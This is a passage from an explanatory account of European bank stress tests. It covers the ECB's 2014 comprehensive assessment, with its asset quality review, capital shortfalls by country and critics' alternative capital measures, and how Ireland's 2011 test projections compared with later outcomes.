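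Some of the €16.2 billion may therefore reflect errors in the challenger models. Suppose a bank has exactly the right provisions on two portfolios, and the model's estimate is €20 million too high for one and €20 million too low for the other. The ECB's rule would add €20 million, although the bank had made no mistake. The teams investigated any model result more than 10% above the bank's, and the bank could defend its own method, so these checks should have caught many false alarms. The ECB defended the rule as prudent, which is reasonable for a supervisor setting capital, but the rule makes the total a biased estimate of the banks' mistakes.

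Hard-to-value securities mattered less. The teams revalued about 5,000 positions that had no reliable market price and reviewed more than 100 models for pricing complex derivatives. The correction was €4.6 billion, including €3.1 billion for the risk that the other party to a derivative would not pay.

### What the corrections came to

| Source of correction | € billion |
|---|---|
| Loan files reviewed | 16.4 |
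| Projection to other loans | 10.3 |
| Challenger models | 16.2 |
| Securities and derivatives | 4.6 |
| Total, before rounding | 47.5 |
| Total after tax and loss guarantees | 33.8 |

By the ECB's standard, the banks had overvalued their assets by €47.5 billion. The common definition and the file review together raised non-performing exposures by €135.9 billion, or 18%. This increase is much larger than the overvaluation because a reclassified loan is rarely worthless, and the bank may already have set money aside for it.

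The review lowered the banks' combined core capital ratio only slightly, from 11.8% to 11.4%. But the corrections varied widely, and at one bank the ratio fell by 5.8 percentage points. The ECB required a ratio of at least 8% after the review, before any stress was applied. Seven banks were below that level on their own figures, and the review pushed another nine below it.

### Carrying the corrections into the stress test

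The EBA wrote the rules for the stress test, and the banks projected their own losses, as they had in 2011. In the adverse scenario, euro-area output was 6.6% lower by 2016 than in the baseline. The banks had to keep a core capital ratio of 5.5% in the adverse scenario and 8% in the baseline.

The banks based their projections on their own uncorrected figures, so the ECB still had to incorporate the review's findings, a step it called the join-up. Part of this step was subtracting the review's corrections, after any tax relief, from each bank's starting capital.

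The other part concerned the projections. Suppose a bank's records show that ten of its 1,000 borrowers defaulted in 2013, and the bank assumes that a recession will double the rate from 1% to 2%. If the file review shows that five more borrowers had in effect defaulted, the bank should start from 1.5% and project 3%. The ECB adjusted the default rates and the share of each loan that banks expected to lose. It also removed double counting, since some losses that a bank had projected for 2014 might be ones the reviewers had already deducted for 2013.

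The ECB published the total capital shortfall at each stage.

| | Shortfall, € billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' own starting figures | 11.2 | |
| After correcting the starting point | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| After also correcting the projections | 24.6 | 2.7 |

The asset quality review accounts for more than half of the final shortfall at 25 banks. It accounts for a much smaller share of the capital that banks lost in the adverse scenario, because correcting their starting point removed only €33.8 billion of the €215.5 billion. One reason for the difference is that the calculation subtracts the correction after the recession losses. If a bank has €30 million to spare, loses €25 million in the recession and then needs a €10 million correction, the whole €5 million shortfall appears to come from the correction.

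Piraeus Bank in Greece shows how much the starting point could matter. It reported a capital ratio of 13.7%, which the review cut to 10.0%. The adverse scenario then reduced the ratio to 4.4%, so the bank failed. Without the review's 3.7-point cut, it would have finished at roughly 8% and passed easily.

Correcting the projections made less difference than correcting the starting point. *Comprehensive Assessment*, the ECB's presentation to analysts (Vesala and Fell, 2014), puts the reduction in capital from the join-up at €12 billion in the adverse scenario. The join-up effects were large only at banks where the review had already found a lot wrong.

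Unlike the EBA in 2011, the ECB left newly raised capital out of its headline result, a shortfall of €24.6 billion based only on capital held at the end of 2013. It listed separately what each bank had raised by September 2014. With that capital included, 13 banks were still short by a total of €9.5 billion.

### Checking the checkers

About 5,000 people in 19 countries reviewed the banks' books. They would not all be equally strict, and some might go easy on their own country's banks, so the ECB collected their results borrower by borrower and compared them. More than 1,000 people at the national authorities checked the reviews, and around 100 at the ECB checked them again. Another 30 or so ECB staff visited the national authorities.

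The ECB queried about 50,000 of the 119,000 loan files. The national authorities defended their treatment of 28,000, and the ECB accepted some explanations and rejected others. The teams changed the remaining 22,000. Some queries were about blank fields or odd entries, so the teams had not necessarily misjudged all 22,000 borrowers. The changes still suggest that the results would have been a good deal less consistent if each country had just sent in its totals.

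At one bank, 12.3% of the borrowers the team had left classified as performing showed two or more warning signs. The average was 4.7% in that country and 3.0% across all the countries. The ECB asked the national authority to justify the decisions and challenged its explanations. Some borrowers turned out to be sound, but the team reclassified many of the others, and the share fell to 6.3%.

Unlike CEBS and the EBA, the ECB could check an odd figure against the loan files. Comparing banks' figures still could not reveal a mistake that every bank was making, but the ECB could sometimes correct such a mistake by overruling the banks' method. Some German banks had valued bad shipping loans using forecasts of what the ships would earn years ahead. This complied with both the accounting rules and the ECB's manual, but the ECB doubted that anyone could forecast shipping markets so far ahead. After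 consulting the German authorities, it made the banks use lower values for the review.

The ECB also challenged the banks' stress test projections, using its own top-down model and a set of benchmarks. A bank that projected unusually low losses had to produce evidence or change its figures. The ECB eventually prescribed the changes itself for 26 banks. Between the first usable submissions and the final results, the banks' combined capital ratio under stress fell by 0.6 percentage points.

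That is more than the 0.4 points that the asset quality review took off the starting ratio. By this measure, challenging the banks' projections mattered at least as much as the review, which gets most of the attention. The €11.2 billion in the first row of the shortfall table already includes the results of those challenges, so the banks on their own would probably have reported a smaller shortfall.

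### Why the checks changed more than in Ireland

The checks more than doubled the capital shortfall in the euro area but had little effect in Ireland. The two exercises checked different things, so the difference in results is not evidence that Irish banks had kept better books in 2011.

The Irish accountants had compared loan totals before provisions, which do not measure what the loans are worth. BlackRock's experts did assess the loans' worth, but the Central Bank subtracted past and future losses together, so it did not need to know which losses the banks should already have recorded.

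The ECB could not use Ireland's approach because it had no outside estimate of total losses. The banks made their projections from their own records, so any mistake in those records would have carried through to the result. Correcting the books was therefore essential in 2014, although it had been almost optional in Ireland.

The ECB's method showed investors more about the banks' current condition. They could see that €33.8 billion of capital had gone before the test's hypothetical recession began, whereas readers of Ireland's results could not separate existing losses from hypothetical ones. But Ireland's method relied less on the banks. If an Irish bank was too optimistic about how its borrowers would cope with a recession, BlackRock's estimate replaced the bank's. In 2014 the ECB had to notice such optimism and persuade the bank to change its estimate.

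### Risks outside the exercise

The stress test did not assess whether a bank could run out of cash, so a bank in the same position as Dexia in July 2011 could have passed again.

The review checked the value of assets but not the calculation of risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the capital ratio. If a bank's models gave its loans an average risk weight of 30% when 40% was right, its capital ratio would look a third higher than it should, and checking the loan files would not reveal the error. The reviewers also excluded most of the banks' liabilities, as well as correctly classified securities whose prices they could observe in markets or derive from market data.

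The exercise also had a gap in its coverage of fines, which several large banks were facing for rigging interest rates, breaking sanctions or mis-selling derivatives. The teams reviewed banks' policies for setting money aside for legal claims and asked for improvements where these were poor, but they did not check the amounts. The stress test did not systematically project future fines either. The ECB explained that a recession scenario gives little guidance on what a court will decide, and that rough guesses would have treated some banks unfairly. It suggested that investors make their own allowance for fines.

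## The European Central Bank as a new supervisor

The comprehensive assessment also came from a different institution than the tests of 2010 and 2011. An EU regulation that came into force in November 2013 created the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), under which the ECB would supervise the euro area's largest banks from 4 November 2014. The regulation required the ECB to assess the banks first, and the ECB published the results on 26 October, nine days before it took over.

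The ECB generally chose banks whose assets exceeded €30 billion or a fifth of their country's GDP, as well as the three largest banks in each country. Smaller banks stayed with their national supervisors. Banco Espírito Santo, a Portuguese bank with about €81 billion of assets, was on the original list, but it collapsed in the summer of 2014, before the ECB gave its verdict.

### Why a newcomer might be easier to believe

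A supervisor that has approved of a bank for years has a reason not to find a shortfall in its accounts. In *Robustness, Validity, and Significance of the ECB’s Asset Quality Review and Stress*, a paper for the European Parliament, Steffen (2014) argued that such incentives partly explained why the 2010 and 2011 tests fell short. National supervisors had failed to stop banks from taking too much risk before the crisis, and some were slow to make them write down bad loans afterwards. Some banks may have been too large or too expensive to close, some governments could not afford to rescue them, and some politicians had close ties to their banks.

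The ECB had no earlier verdicts on these banks to defend, and it did not answer to any single government or national banking industry. It also had a reason to find losses before it took over supervision on 4 November, because people would blame national supervisors for losses found by then but the ECB for any that came to light later. Steffen warned that if old loans caused banks to fail soon after the takeover, the failures could severely damage the ECB's credibility.

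Suppose a supervisor finds that a bank is missing €500 million of provisions, and there is a 40% chance that the gap will become public anyway. If the supervisor approved of the bank last year, disclosing the gap is certain to embarrass it, so it has a reason to keep quiet and hope the gap stays hidden. It will speak up only if being caught would do it more than two and a half times as much harm as admitting the mistake. A new supervisor loses nothing by disclosing the gap before it takes over, and if it keeps quiet, it has a 40% chance of being blamed later.

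A new supervisor's advantage fades quickly. Once the ECB had published its own assessments, finding another old hole in the same bank's balance sheet would mean admitting that it had missed something in 2014.

The handover date also gave national authorities a reason not to expose losses, because any loss that stayed hidden until November would become the ECB's problem. Steffen suspected that they wanted small shortfalls in 2014 because they hoped to share the cost with other countries later. The national authorities also organised the file reviews and supplied much of the information, so the argument for believing the ECB holds only if it could catch an authority that was protecting its banks. The ECB evidently caught some mistakes, since the review teams changed 22,000 loan files after its queries, but there is no way to know how many it missed.

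### A lender with something to lose

The ECB had dealt with these banks before it became their supervisor. It had bought government bonds in 2010 and 2011 to calm the markets, and in 2011 and 2012 it made large long-term loans to banks, repeatedly lowering its standards for collateral. Steffen thought some of this money had gone to banks that were probably insolvent and had let national supervisors put off dealing with them. Harsh results in 2014 could therefore have embarrassed the ECB as a lender, and might have restarted the panic it had spent three years trying to stop. A commentator in the New Statesman thought the ECB wanted a review just tough enough to be credible, but not so tough that depositors queued to withdraw their money.

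It was also unclear who would pay for a large shortfall. The US Treasury had backed the 2009 test, and Ireland and Spain had rescue loans available before they published their final results. In 2014 banks had to try private investors first. Governments could then step in, subject to EU rules on state aid and on making creditors share the losses. Steffen was unsure how these rules would work, and whether the euro area's rescue fund would help a country that could not afford to support its banks. He thought this uncertainty might tempt the ECB to weaken the test in advance. When a journalist asked whether governments might have to pay, the ECB's vice-president, Vítor Constâncio, declined to speculate, according to the European Central Bank's *Transcript of the comprehensive assessment press conference (with Q&A)* (2014).

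Steffen had identified a motive for a weak test, but that did not show the test was weak. Constâncio replied to doubts about its severity by comparing it with earlier European exercises. After two years of the adverse scenario, output was 5.1% below the baseline, compared with 3% or 4% in the earlier exercises. The median bank's capital ratio fell by 4.0 percentage points. The ECB compared this with 2.1 points in the EBA's 2011 test, 2.9 in the American test of 2014 and an average of 3.9 in Spain in 2012, though it warned that the figures were not fully comparable. But a tester that wanted few failures could combine a harsh scenario with a generous definition of capital, and critics soon accused the ECB of doing so.

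The SSM regulation required the ECB to keep supervision separate from monetary policy, and in September 2014 the ECB adopted internal rules for doing so. The separation was incomplete, because a new Supervisory Board prepared supervisory decisions but the Governing Council, which also sets interest rates, had to adopt them. The two bodies adopted the results of the comprehensive assessment in successive meetings, according to the European Central Bank's *SSM Quarterly Report* (2014).

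### Who worked for whom

The ECB could not have done the work alone, since it had fewer than 900 staff for its new role by early November. National authorities appointed the review teams, including the outside auditors, and were the first to check the teams' work. The ECB wrote the rules and answered more than 8,000 questions about them. National authorities needed its written approval for any significant departure from the rules. An outside consultancy helped the ECB design and run the exercise. The banks still made their own stress projections.

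Excluding a bank's own auditor and day-to-day supervisors from its review prevented people from reviewing their own work. It did less to address the conflicts of interest of the organisations involved. A national authority was still responsible for a review that might show it had supervised a bank badly, even though the bank's day-to-day supervisors took no part. That authority also appointed the outside audit firm, which might hope for more work from it.

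The ECB's staff were not all outsiders either. About 200 people from national authorities worked there temporarily during the preparations, and many of them won jobs at the ECB. From November a joint team of ECB and national staff, led by an ECB coordinator, supervised each large bank. Including national staff was sensible, because a bank could easily mislead a team in which nobody knew its history. But many of these people had supervised the same banks before, so much of what was new about the supervisor was its chain of command.

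Banks also saw partial and preliminary results before publication and had 48 hours to comment, which gave them a chance to lobby for better results. Danièle Nouy, who chaired the Supervisory Board, said the resulting corrections were mostly insignificant and included fixes to factual errors, such as figures entered on the wrong line. Constâncio called their effect on the overall figures negligible.

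### Twenty-five banks fall short

The table adds up the ECB's published results by country, in billions of euros. The fourth column uses capital held at the end of 2013, and the fifth also counts what the banks had raised by the end of September 2014. Small differences are due to rounding.

| Country | Banks short | Correction to asset values | Shortfall | Still uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9 | 12.0 | 9.67 | 3.31 |
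| Greece | 3 | 7.6 | 8.72 | 2.69 |
| Cyprus | 3 | 0.9 | 2.37 | 0.18 |
| Portugal | 1 | 1.6 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| Austria | 1 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Ireland | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Belgium | 2 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Germany | 1 | 6.7 | 0.23 | 0 |
| France | 1 | 5.6 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Slovenia | 2 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spain | 1 | 3.0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Eight others | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 47.5 | 24.62 | 9.47 |

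Italian and Greek banks accounted for three-quarters of the shortfall, and Eurobank in Greece and Monte dei Paschi di Siena in Italy together made up more than a third of the total. The reviewers cut the asset values of German and French banks by €12.3 billion, but only one bank in each country failed the assessment, and both specialised in housing finance.

The corrections were largest in Greece and smallest in Spain, relative to risk-weighted assets. Spain's banks had already been through the 2012 review, so the teams should have had less left to find. But lenient Spanish teams would also have produced a low figure, and an outsider has to rely on the ECB's central checks to rule that out.

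Twelve of the 25 banks had already raised enough capital to cover their shortfalls. Five of the other 13 did not need to raise more. Eurobank and National Bank of Greece had agreed restructuring plans with the European Commission that removed all or nearly all of their shortfalls. Two Slovenian banks could cover theirs from earnings. Dexia, which had passed the July 2011 test just before its break-up, failed this time but was already winding down with a state guarantee. The remaining eight had to raise about €6 billion, according to *Was the ECB's Comprehensive Assessment up to standard?* (Willem Pieter de Groen, 2014).

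Banks with a shortfall had to submit a plan by 10 November. They had six months from the results to cover a shortfall from the asset quality review or the baseline scenario, and nine months to cover one from the adverse scenario. The ECB said it would treat the result as a minimum when it next set the capital requirement for any of these banks that it supervised directly.

The ECB published a standard set of figures for each bank, including its capital ratio before and after the review, its results in both scenarios, and the corrections to each type of asset. De Groen, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, thought this comparable information was the main value of the exercise. He wanted the ECB to repeat the exercise every year and to publish more about what each bank owed, so that outsiders could test the banks against other capital rules.

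### €25 billion or €450 billion?

The finance professors Viral Acharya and Sascha Steffen had predicted a much worse result. In *Falling short of expectations?* (January 2014), they expected a thorough review to reveal a substantial lack of capital in both southern and northern Europe. Their benchmark estimate of the shortfall at 39 listed banks was €450 billion, according to the World Economic Forum's *How reliable is the ECB bank assessment?* (2014). In *Making sense of the comprehensive assessment* (2014), they reported that their estimates from other models ranged from €80 billion to more than €700 billion.

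Their main measure, called SRISK, starts from share prices. They assumed that stock markets around the world fell by 40% and estimated from the past behaviour of each bank's shares how far those shares would fall. They then required the bank's remaining market value to equal at least 5.5% of its total assets, without any risk weights. If *D* is what the bank owes and *W* is the market value of its shares after the crash,

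shortfall = 0.055 × (*D* + *W*) − *W*.

The invented bank from the first section shows how much the choice of measure matters. At the end of its milder recession, it had core capital of €42 million, debts of €940 million and risk-weighted assets of €600 million. Suppose also that investors valued its shares at €40 million before the crash and €20 million after it.

| € million | Capital after stress | Required at 5.5% | Result |
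|---|---|---|---|
| Core capital against risk-weighted assets, as in the ECB's test | 42 | 33 | 9 above |
| Core capital against total assets | 42 | 54 | 12 short |
| Market value against total assets (SRISK) | 20 | 53 | 33 short |

The ECB's measure especially favoured banks with low risk weights. Acharya and Steffen (2014) pointed out in *Measuring risk in Europe's banking stress test* that risk-weighted assets at large German and French banks were only about a quarter of total assets. For such a bank, a 5.5% requirement amounts to about 1.4% of total assets. Many of these weights came from the banks' own models, which the asset quality review did not check.

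Acharya and Steffen then took the losses from the ECB's adverse scenario and changed only the capital requirement, to 5.5% of total assets. The resulting shortfalls followed a similar pattern across countries to SRISK, whereas the ECB's results had been slightly negatively correlated with it. The disagreement was therefore mostly about how much capital a bank should have left after its losses, and much less about the size of the losses.

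This also changed their explanation. In October they had suggested that national regulators might have used their discretion to influence the results, but in November they attributed the gap to risk weights. The later explanation is better supported and does not require anyone to have protected a particular bank.

The country comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. Acharya and Steffen compared totals in euros, so a country with very large banks will tend to have large losses, surpluses and SRISK simply because of their size. Share prices can also be low because investors expect years of poor profits, even if the bank's loans are sound. The range from €80 billion to over €700 billion shows how much the estimates depend on the model.

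De Groen applied different rules to the ECB's adverse results, counted the capital raised by September, and reached a less dramatic conclusion. A minimum leverage ratio of 3%, which was likely to become compulsory in 2018, would have left 34 banks short by a total of almost €21 billion. The shortfall more than tripled with each extra percentage point, to €80 billion at 4% and €256 billion at 5%. More of the banks that fell short on this measure were in northern Europe.

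At the press conference, Constâncio said the banks were healthier than many recent analyses had claimed, and cited their average starting capital ratio of almost 12%. That ratio did not answer the criticism, because it used the disputed risk weights. The ECB gave a more direct reply two years later, after Acharya, Steffen and Diane Pierret had made new estimates for the 51 banks in the EBA's 2016 stress test. Their estimated shortfall was €5.6 billion with the 2014 threshold, €123 billion with American thresholds and €640 billion with a 40% fall in share prices.

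In an October 2016 letter responding to these estimates, the European Central Bank objected that the EU had not yet settled its leverage requirement, and offered the international minimum of 3% as a guide. It also said that the assumed fall in share prices differed from the official test's scenario. These are reasonable objections to ordering banks to raise €640 billion, but less convincing reasons for judging banks on a single ratio, since a supervisor can publish a second ratio without making it compulsory.

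### Capital rules that differed by country

The ECB had given all the banks one definition of a bad loan, but the definition of capital varied by country. New EU rules had tightened what counted as core capital in 2014, and countries could phase in the changes at different speeds.

One example is deferred tax assets, the tax savings that a bank expects to make in future, often because it can set past losses against later profits. Many of them have value only if the bank makes enough profit, so they protect it poorly in a long recession. Suppose two banks in different countries each have €60 million of capital, including €10 million of these assets, and risk-weighted assets of €600 million. If national rules for 2014 make one bank deduct a fifth of the tax assets from its capital and the other deduct all of them, the first reports a capital ratio of 9.7% and the second 8.3%.

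VoxEU's *2014 EU-wide bank stress test lacks credibility* criticized the treatment of tax assets and the lack of a rigorous leverage test, and concluded that neither the total shortfall nor the pattern of failures was believable. In *EU banks*, the economist Morris Goldstein (2014) also considered the capital ratios unreliable.

The ECB answered that it had to apply the law as it stood. It had removed one national difference by making all banks recognise a growing share of their unrealised gains and losses on certain government bonds. It also published how much each bank benefited from the transitional rules, so anyone could subtract the benefit. Nouy said the ECB would soon be able to choose among many of the national options itself and would try to make the definition more consistent.

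De Groen recalculated the capital shortfalls using the legal minimum of 4.5% instead of the ECB's 5.5%, and counted the capital banks had raised by September. Under the transitional rules, 10 banks fell short by about €6 billion. Under the final rules, 17 banks fell short by €30 billion, which is more than the ECB's headline figure despite the lower threshold. The ECB had disclosed enough for a critic to show how much its result depended on the definition of capital.

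### The missing deflation scenario

Inflation in the euro area had dropped to about 0.3% by October 2014, and many people worried that prices would start to fall. Falling prices are dangerous for banks because borrowers' incomes tend to fall while their debts stay the same. A journalist at the press conference asked how a test that included no deflation scenario could be credible.

Constâncio replied that the ECB had left out deflation because it did not think deflation would happen. He added that the adverse scenario did include very low inflation: 0.3% in 2016, compared with 1.6% in the baseline. Another journalist asked why the adverse scenario assumed inflation of 1% for 2014 when the actual rate was already lower. Constâncio said forecasters had expected about 1% when the ECB and its partners designed the scenario, and that a stress test is not a forecast.

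His answers are hard to reconcile. If a stress test is not a forecast, the ECB's belief that deflation would not happen was no reason to exclude it, because an adverse scenario is supposed to include unlikely events. His better argument was that other parts of the scenario were harsher than reality. For example, it assumed that government borrowing costs would rise sharply, when they had fallen.

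The ECB's role in monetary policy may have made a deflation scenario difficult to include. The ECB was responsible for keeping inflation from falling too low, so publishing such a scenario could have looked like an admission that it might fail.

### From a single exercise to routine supervision

Steffen also raised a problem that better loan data could not fix. The test examined banks one at a time and assumed that each kept the same balance sheet throughout the recession. In a real crisis, banks sell assets to raise cash, which pushes down prices and causes losses at other banks holding the same assets, so a bank that looks safe on its own may not be safe when its competitors are all selling. A year later, in *The role of stress testing in supervision and macroprudential policy*, Constâncio acknowledged that system-wide tests had so far concentrated on bank solvency.

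After November 2014, the joint supervisory teams had to follow up on the findings at every bank, including those that had passed. They checked whether banks had corrected breaches of accounting rules, and could require extra capital for risks that the ECB had found but the accounts did not have to show. They also had to deal with weaknesses in the banks' data and procedures, which a capital ratio does not capture.

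The ECB had also included three Lithuanian banks in the 2014 assessment so that they could join the SSM when Lithuania adopted the euro in January 2015. When the ECB reviews a bank on entry, it keeps some of the advantage of being a new supervisor, because it has no earlier verdict on that bank to defend. When it re-examines a bank it already supervises, it has the same reason to overlook its past mistakes as the national supervisors had to overlook theirs.

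## How the Irish and euro-area verdicts held up

Ireland's 2011 stress test covered the three years to the end of 2013. In early 2013, the Central Bank of Ireland's *PCAR 2011 Review* compared the test's projections with what had happened by the end of June 2012, the halfway point. It covers AIB (which had taken over EBS), Bank of Ireland, and Permanent TSB (the bank left after Irish Life & Permanent sold its insurance business to the state).

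The Central Bank was assessing its own work, but it published enough figures for readers to redo much of the comparison. The Irish economy had mostly done worse than the milder base scenario and better than the stress scenario. House prices, for example, fell by 16.7% in 2011, which was between the falls assumed in the two scenarios.

### Loan losses at the halfway point

In the stress scenario, the banks would add €17.8 billion of provisions over three years, on top of the €9.9 billion they had already made. After 18 months they had added €11.3 billion, which was 63% of the three-year total in the stress scenario and 112% of the total in the base scenario.

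| Added provisions, € billion | AIB | Bank of Ireland | Permanent TSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base scenario, three years | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Stress scenario, three years | 8.6 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Actual, first 18 months | 7.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Actual as a share of stress | 82% | 36% | 74% |

The amounts for Permanent TSB are what remains of the totals after subtracting the other two banks.

Doubling the 18-month figure would put three-year losses at €22.6 billion, well above the stress scenario. The Central Bank warned against this extrapolation because the stricter guidelines it issued in December 2011 had probably made the banks recognise losses earlier.

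The number of borrowers in default was also high, and the guidelines do not explain that. By June 2012 borrowers had defaulted on €17.5 billion of mortgages, including loans since written off. BlackRock's stress estimates implied €21.3 billion by the end of 2013. For all other loans, defaults had reached €27.3 billion, compared with an implied €28.1 billion. The €28.1 billion is a rough figure because the Central Bank derived it from BlackRock's loss estimates and made no allowance for borrowers who recover.

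Provisions had risen less than defaults partly because AIB expected to recover more from each bad loan than BlackRock had assumed. AIB's provisions covered 37% of its defaulted mortgages, whereas BlackRock's estimates implied 52%. At the higher rate, AIB would have needed about €1.2 billion more in provisions for its €8.1 billion of defaulted mortgages. So in mid-2012 it was too early to conclude that BlackRock had been too pessimistic about the total.

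BlackRock's explanation for mortgage defaults was holding up less well. In the stockbroker Davy's report *Irish mortgage arrears analysis*, Mac Coille, Lyons and colleagues (2012) estimated that more than half of Irish mortgages were in negative equity. Yet only 10.2% of owner-occupiers were at least 90 days behind on their payments. Long-term unemployment and falling employment explained most of the rise in arrears, as the banks had argued in 2011, and the link with negative equity looked weak. Banks had also repossessed hardly any homes, contrary to BlackRock's assumption.

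Mac Coille and colleagues still expected eventual mortgage losses of €10 billion to €11.5 billion. BlackRock's estimate over the full life of the mortgages, which is the closer comparison, was €16.9 billion. The brokers' forecast was higher than the roughly €9 billion in the stress scenario, but that scenario covered only three years, so the difference doesn't show that the test was too mild.

### The asset sales that cost less than expected

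The test and the outcome differed most in losses on loans the banks were due to sell. The stress scenario allowed €13.2 billion for these losses, and by June 2012 the banks had lost about €3.4 billion. Not all of the other €9.8 billion was a saving, because many of the sales had not happened.

Permanent TSB accounts for €2.2 billion of the difference. It had sold almost nothing, because the European Commission was still considering its restructuring plan. The government had also cancelled the transfer of smaller developer loans to NAMA, so AIB and Bank of Ireland kept them and recorded losses on them gradually.

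The comparison is cleanest for Bank of Ireland, which had almost finished its other sales. It lost €0.8 billion on them, a third of the €2.4 billion in the stress scenario. AIB had lost only €0.5 billion, compared with €4.7 billion in the scenario, but it still had more than €4 billion of loans to sell. AIB had also made larger provisions than planned on loans it intended to sell, so some of the cost was recorded as provisions rather than as losses on sales.

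Even so, the Central Bank, working with the banks and another adviser, had clearly assumed discounts that were too large, at least for Bank of Ireland. BlackRock was not responsible for this, because its loan-loss estimates left out the loans being discounted. Those estimates were turning out to be roughly plausible.

### Did the banks have too much capital?

In June 2012 the three banks had €9.2 billion more core capital than the rescue programme's 10.5% ratio required. About €15 billion of their capital was money that the 2011 test had made them raise, on top of what they already owed from 2010. Without it, their combined ratio would have been about 7%, and they would have been almost €6 billion short. The banks had therefore needed more than a third of the new capital by the halfway point. They had another 18 months of losses to come, so the surplus did not show that the Central Bank had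 asked for too much.

The Irish Life & Permanent shareholders who objected to the capital requirement had a case about the amount, but their bank, Permanent TSB, could not have survived without some rescue. Its capital ratio in June 2012 was 20.5%, almost twice the minimum, which seems to support their objection. However, it had €3.1 billion of core capital and had obtained €3.3 billion since the test, from the state and from buying back its own debt below face value, so it would have had no capital left without that money.

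Bank of Ireland's shareholders had a better argument, because their bank's losses had reached little more than a third of those projected under stress. Even without the capital it raised because of the test, the bank was doing better than both scenarios had projected. But the Central Bank could not have known in March 2011 which bank would do better than expected, and a bank that turned out to need the money could not easily have raised it later.

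In the ECB's 2014 assessment, AIB and Bank of Ireland passed, but Permanent TSB was €0.85 billion short in the adverse scenario and turned to private investors for new capital in 2015. Three and a half years after the 2011 requirement, the bank whose shareholders had complained most about excess capital had too little. This shows how quickly a large cushion can disappear at a bank that is still losing money, though it does not prove that the requirement was right for Permanent TSB, since the ECB used a new scenario and a later balance sheet. Low interest rates made the problem worse. Honohan explains that many Irish mortgages paid a rate tied to the ECB's, which limited what the banks could earn.

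AIB also remained vulnerable. In July 2016 it was among the worst performers in the EBA's next test, along with Monte dei Paschi and Royal Bank of Scotland (The Irish Times, *AIB performs poorly in latest European bank stress test*).

### Did depositors and investors come back?

The Central Bank wanted a test that people would believe, and deposits are one sign of whether they did. AIB lost €5.5 billion of deposits in 2011, excluding those it took over with EBS and from Anglo. Financial firms and international companies withdrew large sums in the first quarter, before the results came out on 31 March. AIB's deposits grew again in the first half of 2012. Permanent TSB's corporate deposits fell by 38% in 2011, to €2.3 billion, then recovered to €3.6 billion by June 2012.

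Bank of Ireland did best. Its deposits grew well beyond the projections even as it began to cut the rates it paid on them, so savers were probably not drawn by rates alone. But much of the growth came from a British subsidiary that collected savings through the Post Office, where British deposit insurance covered most customers. The Irish government was also still guaranteeing many deposits at home. Savers covered by either scheme did not need to trust the bank's loan valuations.

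The fall in the banks' debts to central banks is also ambiguous evidence of confidence in them. Bank of Ireland reduced this borrowing by €8 billion in 18 months. AIB's fell too, but partly because the state had given it €11.1 billion, which reduced its need to borrow regardless of how much anyone trusted it.

Investments made without a guarantee are more informative. In July 2011 a group of mostly North American investors agreed to buy about a third of Bank of Ireland from the state for roughly €1.1 billion. No other tested bank attracted such an investment, and Bank of Ireland stayed out of majority state ownership. The Central Bank reports that private share sales supplied 11% of the €21 billion of equity the test required. The government and the state pension reserve fund supplied 65%, and most of the rest came from holders of the banks' riskier debt, who accepted less than its face value.

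In January 2013 the state also sold its contingent capital notes in Bank of Ireland, which it had bought in July 2011, for 101% of their face value. The notes paid 10% a year and would turn into shares if the bank's capital ratio fell below 8.25%. The ratio had been 14% in June 2012, so the bank would have had to lose about another €3.5 billion to reach that point. Private investors were now willing to take this risk, and the state made a small profit. The buyers thought the bank would probably survive, but they still wanted a high return in case it did not. At the sale price the notes returned almost 10% a year, which is a lot for a five-year note.

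It is difficult to say how much of this was due to the test, because Ireland received other help at the same time. The interest rate on ten-year Irish government bonds rose from about 10% when the results appeared to about 14% by mid-July 2011. It fell sharply only after euro-area leaders agreed on 21 July to make Ireland's rescue loans cheaper and longer. The investors in Bank of Ireland announced their deal a few days later. In the summer of 2012 the ECB promised to buy the bonds of governments in difficulty if necessary, and borrowing costs fell across southern Europe and Ireland. The sale of the notes came after that promise.

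This order of events counts against the simplest explanation, that a convincing test restored confidence in Ireland. The test may still have been necessary. Investors were unlikely to buy a third of a bank without some idea of its losses, which BlackRock's figures gave them. Cheaper loans made the state safer but did not reveal what the mortgages were worth. Event studies can't settle the matter either, because they measure price moves on the day of an announcement, which capture surprise rather than trust over several years.

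In August 2012, almost 17 months after the results, Mac Coille and colleagues wrote that investors still questioned how much the banks would lose on mortgages, and that this uncertainty was limiting the banks' access to affordable funding. The brokers thought capital was sufficient, because the banks had used only about €1 billion of the €9.5 billion set aside for losses on asset sales. But unresolved bad loans made even a well-capitalised bank hard to value, and the brokers thought investors wanted the banks to deal with those loans, even if doing so lowered their capital ratios.

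### What a later failure proves

Bruegel's *Still vulnerable* reported that the results of the ECB's 2014 assessment brought relief to financial markets and that observers considered the assessment broadly credible, unlike the EBA's 2011 exercises. But Douglas Elliott warned in a commentary for Brookings (2014) that the ECB would now be held responsible for any major banking problem in Europe. He expected that if a bank later got into trouble, people would not distinguish between a new problem and an old weakness that the ECB had missed.

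The distinction greatly affects what we can conclude from a failure. In the first section's example, the lenient tester passes 90% of unsound banks and the strict tester passes 10%. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 banks are unsound, that half of the unsound banks that pass the test fail within three years, and that later shocks cause 5% of the sound banks to fail too.

| Banks that pass and later fail | Lenient tester | Strict tester |
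|---|---|---|
| Unsound when tested | 45 | 5 |
| Sound when tested | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 90 | 50 |

An observer who starts out 50% sure that the tester is lenient, and then sees a bank pass the test and later fail, should raise that chance to 90 in 140, or 64%. If investigators then establish that the bank was already unsound when tested, the chance rises to 90%. If they establish that it was sound, the chance returns to 50%, because both kinds of tester pass every sound bank. The failure alone is therefore modest evidence of leniency, and most of the information comes from finding out when the losses arose.

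A bank's survival is also weak evidence that it deserved to pass. Most of the banks that passed in 2014 survived, but most of them did not face the adverse scenario, and an unsound bank can last for years in a calm economy. A bank that fails the test and later collapses counts in the tester's favour, although people may reasonably ask why nobody fixed it in the meantime.

### Greece, a year later

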